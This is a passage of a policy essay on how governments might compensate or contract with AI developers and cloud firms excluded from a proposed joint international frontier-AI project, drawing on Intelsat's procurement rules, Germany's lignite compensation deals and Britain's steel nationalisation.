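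Supply contracts suit cloud companies, chip makers and SpaceX, which already leases out computers. Forethought suggests that governments commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, which would reduce the risk for Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. This commitment costs little if the project needs the chips, but a lot if the project later decides to slow down. Whoever runs a data centre also has access to its machines. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founding members, if technically feasible, but computers normally have to reassemble the weights to run the model.

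Leaving companies free to develop models below the frontier suits Google and Meta, which can run search and advertising without the world's best model, and it also suits smaller companies. The project loses some sales and has to pay inspectors. Forethought would allow exceptions to its limit of 10²⁷ operations only if the project could verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

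As training methods improve, a fixed limit on computation allows more capable models. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, in two years 10²⁷ operations will achieve what 9 × 10²⁷ would today. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the project would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁶. Forethought would let the project change the limit, so a firm that accepts the freedom to train below it can't know how much of that freedom will remain in two years.

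### How Intelsat shared out its contracts

European governments insisted that their companies get a share of the work of building Intelsat's satellites, and the 1964 agreement gave them a conditional one. Under the agreement (FCDO, 1966), Intelsat's governing committee and COMSAT, its manager, were to buy the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, the committee and COMSAT were to spread contracts among member countries roughly in proportion to investment. The rule also covered major subcontracts, and COMSAT needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000.

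On a strict reading, a British firm that bid $10.5 million would lose to an American firm that bid $10 million, however little work Britain had received. The rule helped Britain only in a tie, and it did not help a country without a space industry.

American companies won all the main contracts. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird from Hughes before Intelsat existed, with no foreign participation. The figures for the next three series come from an American position paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*.

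| Satellites | Main contractor | Contract price ($ million) | Subcontracts outside the US ($ million) | Foreign part |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intelsat II | Hughes | 32.7 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Intelsat III | TRW | 32.4 | 2.2 | 7% |
| Intelsat IV | Hughes | 54.8 | 19.4 | 35% |

On Intelsat IV, British firms were due to get 13.4% of the contract, although Britain's investment share was 7.3%. France also got more than its investment share, Germany got about its share, and Canada and Italy got less than theirs.

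European firms had become more competent by then, and American manufacturers had formed partnerships with them. But the position paper admits to "considerable bending" of the rule on price, so Intelsat spread work partly to keep members content. The paper estimates that European participation added $4.4 million to the price of Intelsat IV, about 8% of the total. France's delegation put the increase at about 5%, according to *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a record of the talks on Intelsat's permanent rules. A British delegate suggested that such estimates relied on a biased source. Even by the higher American estimate, Intelsat paid only about 23 cents extra for each dollar of work it sent abroad.

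Most members still got no contracts, and several wanted compensation for paying higher prices to support other countries' industries. Poland's observer said that less industrialized countries paid twice, because they could not win Intelsat's orders and usually had to buy their earth stations from the countries that did. France suggested that contractors put 2% or 3% of the value of their contracts into a fund for technical assistance. Britain replied that the poorer members already benefited because the rich members' heavy traffic kept charges down for everyone.

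The permanent agreement of 1971 dropped the link to investment. Its procurement rule, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Article XIII*, requires open international tenders. If bids tie, the contract must be awarded in the way that best stimulates worldwide competition.

By then, members who wanted more work for their companies were looking beyond Intelsat's contracts. The United States had wanted Intelsat to have a world monopoly. According to a paper from De Kamer, Belgium's lower house, most European countries and Japan insisted on keeping the option of regional satellite systems so that their electronics companies would get a share of the business. Regional satellites led to some competition and duplication, which did little harm, but a regional exception for frontier AI would bring back the race that the joint project exists to prevent.

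Intelsat used contracts to satisfy governments, whose companies mostly had no satellite business to lose. A joint AI project would have to use the same pool of contracts to satisfy both allied governments and excluded firms. If the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal divided contracts in proportion to their investment, about 22% of the work would go outside the United States, leaving less for the American firms with the most reason to oppose the project.

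Intelsat's contractors also had to let any member use inventions that came directly out of Intelsat work, free of charge but only for Intelsat's satellites. A similar rule in an AI project would make developers reluctant to contribute their best ideas. It would also be dangerous, because a better training method works in any data centre, and inspectors may not notice someone using it.

### One developer or several?

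Forethought leaves open whether the project would hire one developer or several, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. It expects that the chance to work on much larger training runs would attract them. Choosing a company requires two-thirds of the votes. The proposal makes no special provision for the companies the project doesn't choose.

Suppose four developers would each stop fighting the project in return for $40 billion. The development work brings $120 billion of profit, which the project divides equally among the firms it hires. It then pays any firm with less than $40 billion the difference in cash. Each developer hired after the first adds $10 billion in delay and coordination costs. Each hired developer also has a 5% chance of letting the model or the training methods escape, which would destroy a monopoly that governments value at $1,000 billion.

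| Firms hired | Profit for each ($ billion) | Cash needed ($ billion) | Delay and coordination ($ billion) | Average loss from leaks ($ billion) | Total cost beyond the contracts ($ billion) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 50 | 170 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 10 | 98 | 188 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 143 | 203 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 185 | 255 |

Hiring one firm is cheapest here, even though the three excluded firms need $120 billion in cash. If each firm has only a 2% chance of a leak, hiring three is cheapest, at a total of about $119 billion, compared with $140 billion for one and $148 billion for all four. The decision therefore depends heavily on how well firms can keep secrets, which governments would struggle to estimate.

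A single winner in this example gets three times what it needs. If the four firms had to compete for the contract, one might do the work for $40 billion of profit. That would free $80 billion for the other three and make hiring one firm the cheapest choice, at $90 billion with the higher leak risk or $60 billion with the lower one. Ministers might still spread the work, because paying a company for work is easier to defend than paying it to drop its opposition.

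But governments may get only one chance to hold a real competition. The ban would stop the losers from practising, so when the first contract ended, the winner might be the only firm able to bid for the next. French delegates warned in 1969 that Intelsat could end up with no defence against a single supplier, or a few that fixed prices between them. They said competition had already cut the cost of Intelsat IV by $9 million. The joint project has a similar reason to keep a second developer in practice, and might accept some extra risk of leaks to do so.

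The losing firms could be given work that reveals less about the training methods. Licences would let them earn money without ever seeing those methods. If licences were worth $25 billion to each of the three firms, the cash they needed would fall by $75 billion, from $120 billion to $45 billion, though some of that $75 billion would come out of the project's own profits. A losing firm could also test the winner's models for dangerous abilities. It would know where to look and would have no interest in hiding a rival's mistakes, though it might exaggerate them.

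### Could government work replace a frontier business?

Government AI work is currently far too small for that. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security, capping each award at $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). At their third-quarter 2026 rates, Anthropic earned that much revenue in little more than a day and OpenAI in less than two. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) describes significant growth in federal AI contracts, but a $200 million award would have to grow about 340-fold to match Anthropic's yearly revenue of $68 billion.

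The US government's $5 billion Genesis Mission, which promotes AI in scientific research, is a larger programme. Washenko (2026) reports in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* that several federal agencies are contributing to it. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI received the entire $5 billion in one year, it would be less than 5% of their combined revenue.

Under the Genesis Mission, companies also contribute resources to the government. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced $159 million in new project awards under the programme, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. On the same day, Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia were contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools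 and computing credits, about 15 times as much. The companies hope the contributions will lead to future revenue, as Host (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*. A company can afford this while it sells its newest models to other customers, but an excluded firm would have no newer models to sell.

Government customers can also leave. By September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Two months later, investors still valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, so they evidently didn't think it needed that work. But a similar decision by the joint project could ruin a firm that relied on it for most of its income. Such a firm would want a long contract with a large cancellation fee.

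The $500 billion firm from the earlier example wanted $115 billion to stop fighting. If the firm is valued at ten times its yearly profit, that equals an extra $11.5 billion of profit a year. If the project paid its contractors a 10% profit, the firm would need $115 billion of work every year. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms manufacturer, has much less revenue than that from all its customers. Licences could produce the same profit with fewer sales. If the firm kept $15 of every $100, as in the hospital example, it would need to sell about $77 billion a year.

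The project might be large enough for its contracts to replace the business that companies lose. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. But most of the money would go on chips, buildings and electricity, so contracts could replace a cloud company's lost business much more easily than a developer's.

Contracts this large could also hide a payment for consent, because outsiders rarely know what the work should cost. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept, an American news site, had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

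### Contractors that want a bigger project

A firm that depends on the project's contracts will try to enlarge the project rather than destroy it. American defence contractors have lobbied for bigger orders for decades. When the Pentagon was deciding how many F-22 fighters to buy, Lockheed Martin advertised that the plane supported 95,000 jobs and had more than 1,000 suppliers in 44 states. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, wanted to stop at 187 aircraft, but a Senate committee added $1.75 billion for seven more. President Obama threatened a veto, and the full Senate removed the money by 58 votes to 40. The senators who voted to keep it included Democrats from California, Connecticut and Washington, states that made parts of the plane.

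It took a veto threat to stop Congress from buying aircraft that Gates, the defence secretary, didn't want. A joint AI project with suppliers in nine countries might be just as hard to shrink. That would protect the project from a new government that wanted to cancel it, which is useful if it is doing its job, but would also make it harder to close if it became dangerous or unnecessary.

Pauses would cause the most trouble. A developer that profits from training models earns less whenever the project stops to test one, and its engineers would be among the main experts advising on whether to stop. Governments could get that advice from someone else and pay the developer for waiting. If it normally earned $12 billion a year and would earn $3 billion during a year's pause, a fee of $9 billion would remove its financial reason to object. The fee would add only 5% to the $180 billion that a year's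 delay costs in the earlier example.

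## Why opposition may survive payment

A developer that accepts money to stand aside relies on governments to keep paying, and the governments rely on the developer to stop opposing the project. Either side may break its promise once it has what it wanted. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2003) explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* why this risk can prevent a deal that would benefit everyone.

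The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will choose the arrangement that creates the most total value, whoever has the rights at the start. Acemoglu argues that the winners from a useful political reform can't always pay off the losers in this way, because nobody can enforce a contract against whoever holds political power. Suppose a reform would make a country richer but remove its ruler from power. The citizens can offer him a pension, but after he steps down he can't make them pay it. If he stays, he can't credibly promise to stop abusing his power.

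An excluded firm would be in much the same position as that ruler. Its power comes from its researchers and its lead over other developers, and it would lose both within a year or two of stopping frontier development. A new government could then cut the payments or tax them away. In March 2009 the insurer AIG, which the US government had just rescued, paid $165 million in bonuses that it owed under existing contracts. Within days the House of Representatives voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90%, though the Senate never passed the bill.

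Independent courts reduce this danger. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress withdrew the rules in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts. A joint project would be harder to sue, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. A careful firm would want the member governments to guarantee the payments and agree in advance which court would hear disputes.

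*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the basic idea. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players could.

### What each safeguard can do

Suppose the firm that would settle for $115 billion could, after accepting, spend $5 billion on a new campaign with a 20% chance of lifting the ban. If lifting the ban were worth $300 billion to the firm, the campaign would be worth $55 billion on average, after subtracting its cost. If the firm received all its money at the start, it would therefore expect to gain by taking the money and then beginning the campaign.

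Ten yearly instalments would give the firm something to lose, provided that the government could stop paying if the firm broke the agreement. But if the firm sees a 5% chance each year that a new government will cancel the remaining payments, it expects to receive only about 80% of the total. It will therefore ask for $143 billion instead of $115 billion, even before counting interest. The instalments also become a weaker deterrent as they run out. When three are left, the firm has at most $43 billion to lose, and the $55 billion campaign becomes attractive again.

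Tradable government bonds protect the firm better. A government that stopped paying them would be defaulting on ordinary investors, and would pay more to borrow later. However, the firm can sell the bonds at once, which leaves the government with nothing to withhold if the firm breaks its promises. The two sides could split the risk by giving the bonds to an independent trustee, who would release some each year as long as the firm kept its promises.

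A firm can also waive its right to sue, which removes the threat of a court suspending the ban but doesn't stop lobbying. A contract that cut off payments whenever a director spoke to a legislator would be hard to enforce and even harder to defend, and shareholders and staff who hadn't signed it could still speak freely.

Limits on restarting give a firm less reason to campaign against the ban, because a firm that has given up its chips, model weights and research team would gain less if the ban ended. These limits are hard to apply to people. California, where many of the researchers work, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements but makes an exception for owners who sell their business. A buyout could therefore bind a founder who sold shares, but probably not a salaried engineer.

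### Germany pays two companies to stop burning lignite

Germany tried several of these safeguards together when it decided to stop generating electricity from lignite, a soft brown coal. Two companies, RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in the east, controlled about 90% of the capacity. A law of August 2020 set closing dates, and in early 2021 the government signed a contract with them that covered their compensation and legal rights. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021) gives the government's estimates of what the deal was worth.

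| | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation agreed in 2021 | €2.6 billion | €1.75 billion |
| Original schedule | 15 equal payments, 2020 to 2034 | 15 equal payments, 2025 to 2039 |
| Value of those payments after allowing for the wait | €1.34 billion | €0.57 billion |
| Germany's estimate of lost profits, on the same basis | €1.53 billion | €1.29 billion |
| European approval | December 2023 | November 2025 |

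The government paid no interest, so spreading the money over 15 years cut its value to about half for RWE and a third for LEAG. The payments also gave the government leverage over the companies, which have to clean up their huge open-pit mines. The contract, published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, lets the government withhold an instalment if a company may be unable to pay for that work. LEAG's compensation goes to special companies set up to fund the clean-up.

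In return, RWE and LEAG accepted the money as settlement of every claim connected with the closures, under German, European or international law, including claims they did not yet know about. They promised not to challenge the closure law in the constitutional court or support anyone else's challenge. They also had to stop their subsidiaries from suing. They could still go to court if the government cut their compensation or broke the contract.

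The government was especially worried about the Energy Charter Treaty, under which foreign energy investors can sue states before private arbitrators. ClientEarth's *The German lignite phase-out contract and investment arbitration* (2020) translates the draft contract's clause on such claims. A company that went to arbitration would forfeit its compensation, and the government could demand back what it had already paid. A company that brought any other forbidden lawsuit would only have to cover the government's legal costs.

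ClientEarth, an environmental law group, preferred to settle the details of the closures by law but conceded that the government could obtain a waiver only through a contract. It also noted that the waiver did not bind the companies' shareholders. RWE had many foreign shareholders and LEAG belonged to a Czech group, and these investors could try to bring their own claims. PowerShift (2022), a campaign group, argued that fear of such claims had given the companies enormous bargaining power. If so, the treaty raised the price of their consent, as K does in the earlier formula.

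The contract also protected the companies if the government closed plants earlier than agreed or introduced a carbon price aimed specifically at lignite. They could then demand new terms and go to a German court if talks failed for a year. A general rise in carbon prices gave them no such right. With five years' notice, the government could also bring closures planned for after 2030 forward by up to three years without paying more. Parliament could still change the law, but some changes would cost it money.

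### Five years of waiting for approval

European Union rules restrict government aid to companies, so Germany could not pay until the European Commission approved. In March 2021 the Commission opened an inquiry. It understood Germany's figures to be based on the plants running for 48 to 70 more years without the closure law, and it doubted that they would have. Much of the estimated loss depended on this. Leaving out four units due to close after 2030 reduced the estimate of RWE's lost profits to €0.64 billion, less than half the value of its compensation.

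RWE meanwhile had to start closing units. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) records that the company had closed six since 2020 without compensation. In 2022 RWE also agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038. Its total compensation stayed at €2.6 billion, but the government reduced the number of instalments from 15 to 10. At the 7.5% annual discount rate Germany used, the faster schedule makes the compensation worth about 11% more. RWE could also run two older units for another 15 months, when electricity prices were very high.

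Rising electricity prices allowed the compensation to go ahead. The average German wholesale price rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany now calculated that RWE would lose €2.2 billion in profits on eight units by the end of 2026. That was more than the €1.7 billion its compensation was worth, and the Commission approved the payment in December 2023. If prices had stayed low, RWE might have closed its plants in return for compensation that the government was not allowed to pay. The contract required the parties to agree on a lawful replacement in that case, but it could not guarantee the same amount.

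LEAG waited almost two years longer. The Commission wanted to make sure LEAG was not overpaid, so the government changed the terms. World Energy reported that about €1.2 billion would cover social costs and the mines, and that the remaining €550 million, for lost profits, would depend on market conditions, carbon prices and the final closing date. The €1.75 billion therefore became a maximum. The Bundestag approved the change on 6 November 2025 and the Commission announced its approval on 18 November, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025).

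An AI developer could not wait that long for its money, and its lenders would not want to. If the Netherlands or another EU country paid part of the compensation, it might need the Commission's approval too. The founders would be wise to get that approval before asking any company to stop.

### Who now wants to keep burning coal

On the agreed schedule, RWE had received about half of its money by the end of 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive, Markus Krebber, said the company was keeping to its 2030 coal exit and that the contract clearly settled the matter, according to trend.at's *Deutsche RWE hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 fest* (2026). Three units would go into reserve for three years.

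Politicians sounded less certain. That month the government delayed a report on the lignite exit, which led people to expect that some plants would run longer (The Express Tribune, *Germany may continue to run some coal plants*, 2026). The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, insisted in September that the exit stood (*Reiche hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 in NRW fest*, 2026). By November the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, where RWE's plants are, doubted the 2030 date because of concerns about electricity supply and prices (Amelang, *NRW state premier casts doubt on 2030 coal exit in Rhineland*, 2026).

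RWE took the compensation and is defending the agreement, while some of the pressure to loosen it comes from government. RWE has other good reasons to defend it. Most of its lignite units dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and it plans to bid for government contracts to build new gas power stations. An excluded AI developer, by contrast, would be giving up its newest and most promising business, and might have no comparable business to move into. The pressure from politicians could be just as strong. If the joint project disappointed them or a rival country moved ahead, members might want private developers back, whatever the developers had signed.

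### British steel

Britain's steel owners also received compensation, but they kept fighting. The Iron and Steel Act of 1949 transferred the shares of about 80 companies to a public corporation in February 1951. As with the railways, the government based the price on stock market quotations and paid about £245 million in guaranteed bonds.

The Conservatives promised to reverse the takeover. They used their majority in the House of Lords to help postpone it until after the next general election, which cut Labour's majority from about 146 seats to five. The minister responsible, George Strauss, told MPs in September 1950 that the steelmakers' federation had refused to help him find people from the industry to run the new corporation. It had also discouraged leading steelmakers from joining.

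The Conservatives won the general election of October 1951, eight months after the takeover. They quickly stopped the corporation from reorganising the industry, and in 1953 passed a law to sell the companies back to private investors. By the early 1960s they had sold nearly all of the large ones. Labour nationalised the industry again in 1967.

The coal owners had also received bonds, so the form of payment doesn't explain the difference. The steelmakers had a much better chance of winning than the coal owners did. Labour had a landslide majority when it took the mines, but by the time it took the steel companies it could lose power at any moment. In the earlier formula, p was close to zero for the coal owners and perhaps a half for the steelmakers. A price based on the stock market did not reflect that difference.

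Steel was also worth fighting for because output was at a record in 1950, while coal had been shrinking for decades and was short of miners. Steelworkers had fewer grievances against their employers than miners did, so a government could return the mills to private owners without fearing that the men would refuse to work for them.

The structure of the steel takeover made it easy to undo. The steel corporation bought shares and left each company with its own name, directors and factories, so the government only had to find new shareholders to reverse the nationalisation. The National Coal Board, by contrast, had absorbed the mines and left the old companies with little but their claims for compensation.

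The steel settlement did not make payment depend on what the owners did next. They could sell their bonds, keep supporting the Conservatives and buy steel shares again later. If a joint project bought Anthropic or OpenAI and left it intact as a subsidiary, the purchase would be just as easy to reverse. Merging the research teams would make it harder to reverse, but would also disrupt the work and could drive away the researchers the project most needs.

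### People whom money may not move

Some of the people who control AI developers have already turned down large sums. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In 2025 Sutskever responded to reports of takeover interest by saying he was flattered but wanted to see the work through. Meta did manage to hire another of the company's founders, Daniel Gross.

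OpenAI's board refused a $97.4 billion offer from a group led by Elon Musk in February 2025 and said the company was not for sale. The refusal is limited evidence that money doesn't matter, because investors already valued OpenAI at far more. Sam Altman's position is stronger evidence. He told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, so a buyout at any price per share would have paid him nothing directly.

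Researchers have refused offers and then changed their minds. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a package from Meta that might have been worth $1.5 billion. Meta disputed the description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta two months later.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Kokotajlo left because he thought the company was being reckless, so people like him might support a joint project, but they might also refuse the waivers and confidentiality agreements they would be asked to sign.

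Distrust of government would be harder to overcome with money. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said the company could not in good conscience agree, even though the refusal put its defence work at risk. Someone who thinks this way would want a say in how the joint project uses its models, and a larger payment would not provide one. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta's shareholder votes, objects to central control because he wants each person to have their own superintelligence. In a 2025 letter he contrasted that aim with the view that superintelligence should be "directed centrally" to automate work.

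Such convictions can also help a joint project. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Altman said in early 2026 that AGI might be better built as a government project, though he thought nationalisation unlikely. These statements were easy to make, and OpenAI could decide that the joint project did not share its values. But governments could ask the company what would satisfy it.

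Staff can also move abroad. In 2025 the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, and wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of the decision. Another researcher of the same name left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. A few moves abroad could give a country outside the agreement much of what the joint project had paid for.

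Companies in countries that stay outside would have little reason to accept payment. The ban would remove their strongest competitors, so they would have more to gain by continuing, as the last firm did in the earlier example. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been its problem, but the ban on exporting advanced chips to China was. Only an offer of chips might tempt such a company, and chips are what the joint project would be least able to give up. Beijing would decide whether DeepSeek could accept, so the offer would have to go to the Chinese government, perhaps as membership or a share of the project's profits.

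### Paying companies that voters distrust

Taxpayers would have to fund these payments, and many of them dislike the industry. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 46% of American voters had a negative view of AI and 26% had a positive one. The poll did not ask about compensation, but a proposal to send AI investors hundreds of billions of dollars would start with little public goodwill.

Someone who shares Bernie Sanders's view that AI companies built their models from other people's work will think a buyout makes the public pay for its own contribution. Compensation would also reward people who may have made a catastrophe more likely, as would the profits that critics of Open Global Investment object to. It could encourage another industry to do something dangerous in the hope of being bought out.

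Governments could reply that delay would cost more than paying the companies. Suppose resistance would hold up the joint project for a year, and another year of racing adds three percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost the world $100 trillion. The delay then costs $3 trillion on average, more than the $2.65 trillion that a cautious tribunal might award to all five American businesses. If the extra risk is only one point, the delay costs $1 trillion, which would still justify spending $750 billion to refund investors, but not paying the tribunal's award.

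This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks the extra risk is zero. It also rewards companies for causing trouble, because the payment depends on how much delay they can threaten. And it works only if payment saves the year, which it might not if a generous deal provoked something like the COMSAT filibuster.

Voters may least want to pay the people whose consent matters most. A government could refund pension funds and small shareholders in full but cap what any one person receives. That would be popular, but it would do the least to reduce opposition, since small shareholders can't block anything. A founder who controls the shareholder vote and cares more about the work than the money might accept a capped payment together with a senior role in the project. Voters might accept the role more readily than a larger payment, unless they thought the founder was the problem.

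### Restricting without paying

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, without buying anything, used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading developer, withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts the episode and argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though a presidential order in June disclaimed one.

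The order shows that a government can act within days if it already has the legal power, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a developer would accept a permanent ban. Judging by its sales in the first half of the year, Anthropic would have lost about $2 billion in sales even if it had sold nothing for those 19 days. A company worth hundreds of times that much has strong reason to comply and repair its relations with the government, but it would have strong reason to fight if it faced losing its whole frontier business.

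A government that imposes a long-term ban without paying may face legal claims, as the Netherlands did from RWE. In 2019 the Dutch parliament banned burning coal for electricity from 2030, which gave RWE and another coal plant owner, Uniper, about ten years' notice but no compensation. In early 2021, at about the time it signed away its claims in Germany, RWE brought a €1.4 billion claim against the Netherlands under the Energy Charter Treaty. A Dutch court rejected its demand for compensation in 2022, and RWE later dropped the treaty claim as well.

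The Netherlands therefore got its ban and paid only legal fees. It could wait for the courts because the ban was years away and the law stayed in force in the meantime. Ten years' notice would be useless in frontier AI, because the joint project would want the companies to stop within months.

Germany paid owners of hard coal plants to close early and threatened to pay nothing to those who waited. From 2020 the government held auctions in which owners named the price at which they would close their plants, and the lowest offers generally won. From 2027 it could order the remaining plants to close without compensation. Owners hurried to bid, and in the first auction the government paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity. That was about €66,000 per megawatt, although it had been prepared to pay up to €165,000. One of the winning plants, Moorburg in Hamburg, had opened only five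 years earlier.

The threat did not deter everyone. AET, a Swiss public utility with a stake in a German hard-coal plant, had signed no waiver. In October 2023 it sued Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, as Alliance Sud's *Gefährlicher Präzedenzfall* recounts.

Four or five AI developers are too few for a competitive auction, but governments could still make an offer that shrinks every month and ends when the ban begins. This would work only if the developers believed that refusing would leave them with less. Germany had already passed its closure law when it held the first auction. If governments made their offers while the ban was still a proposal, each developer could wait to see whether it became law.
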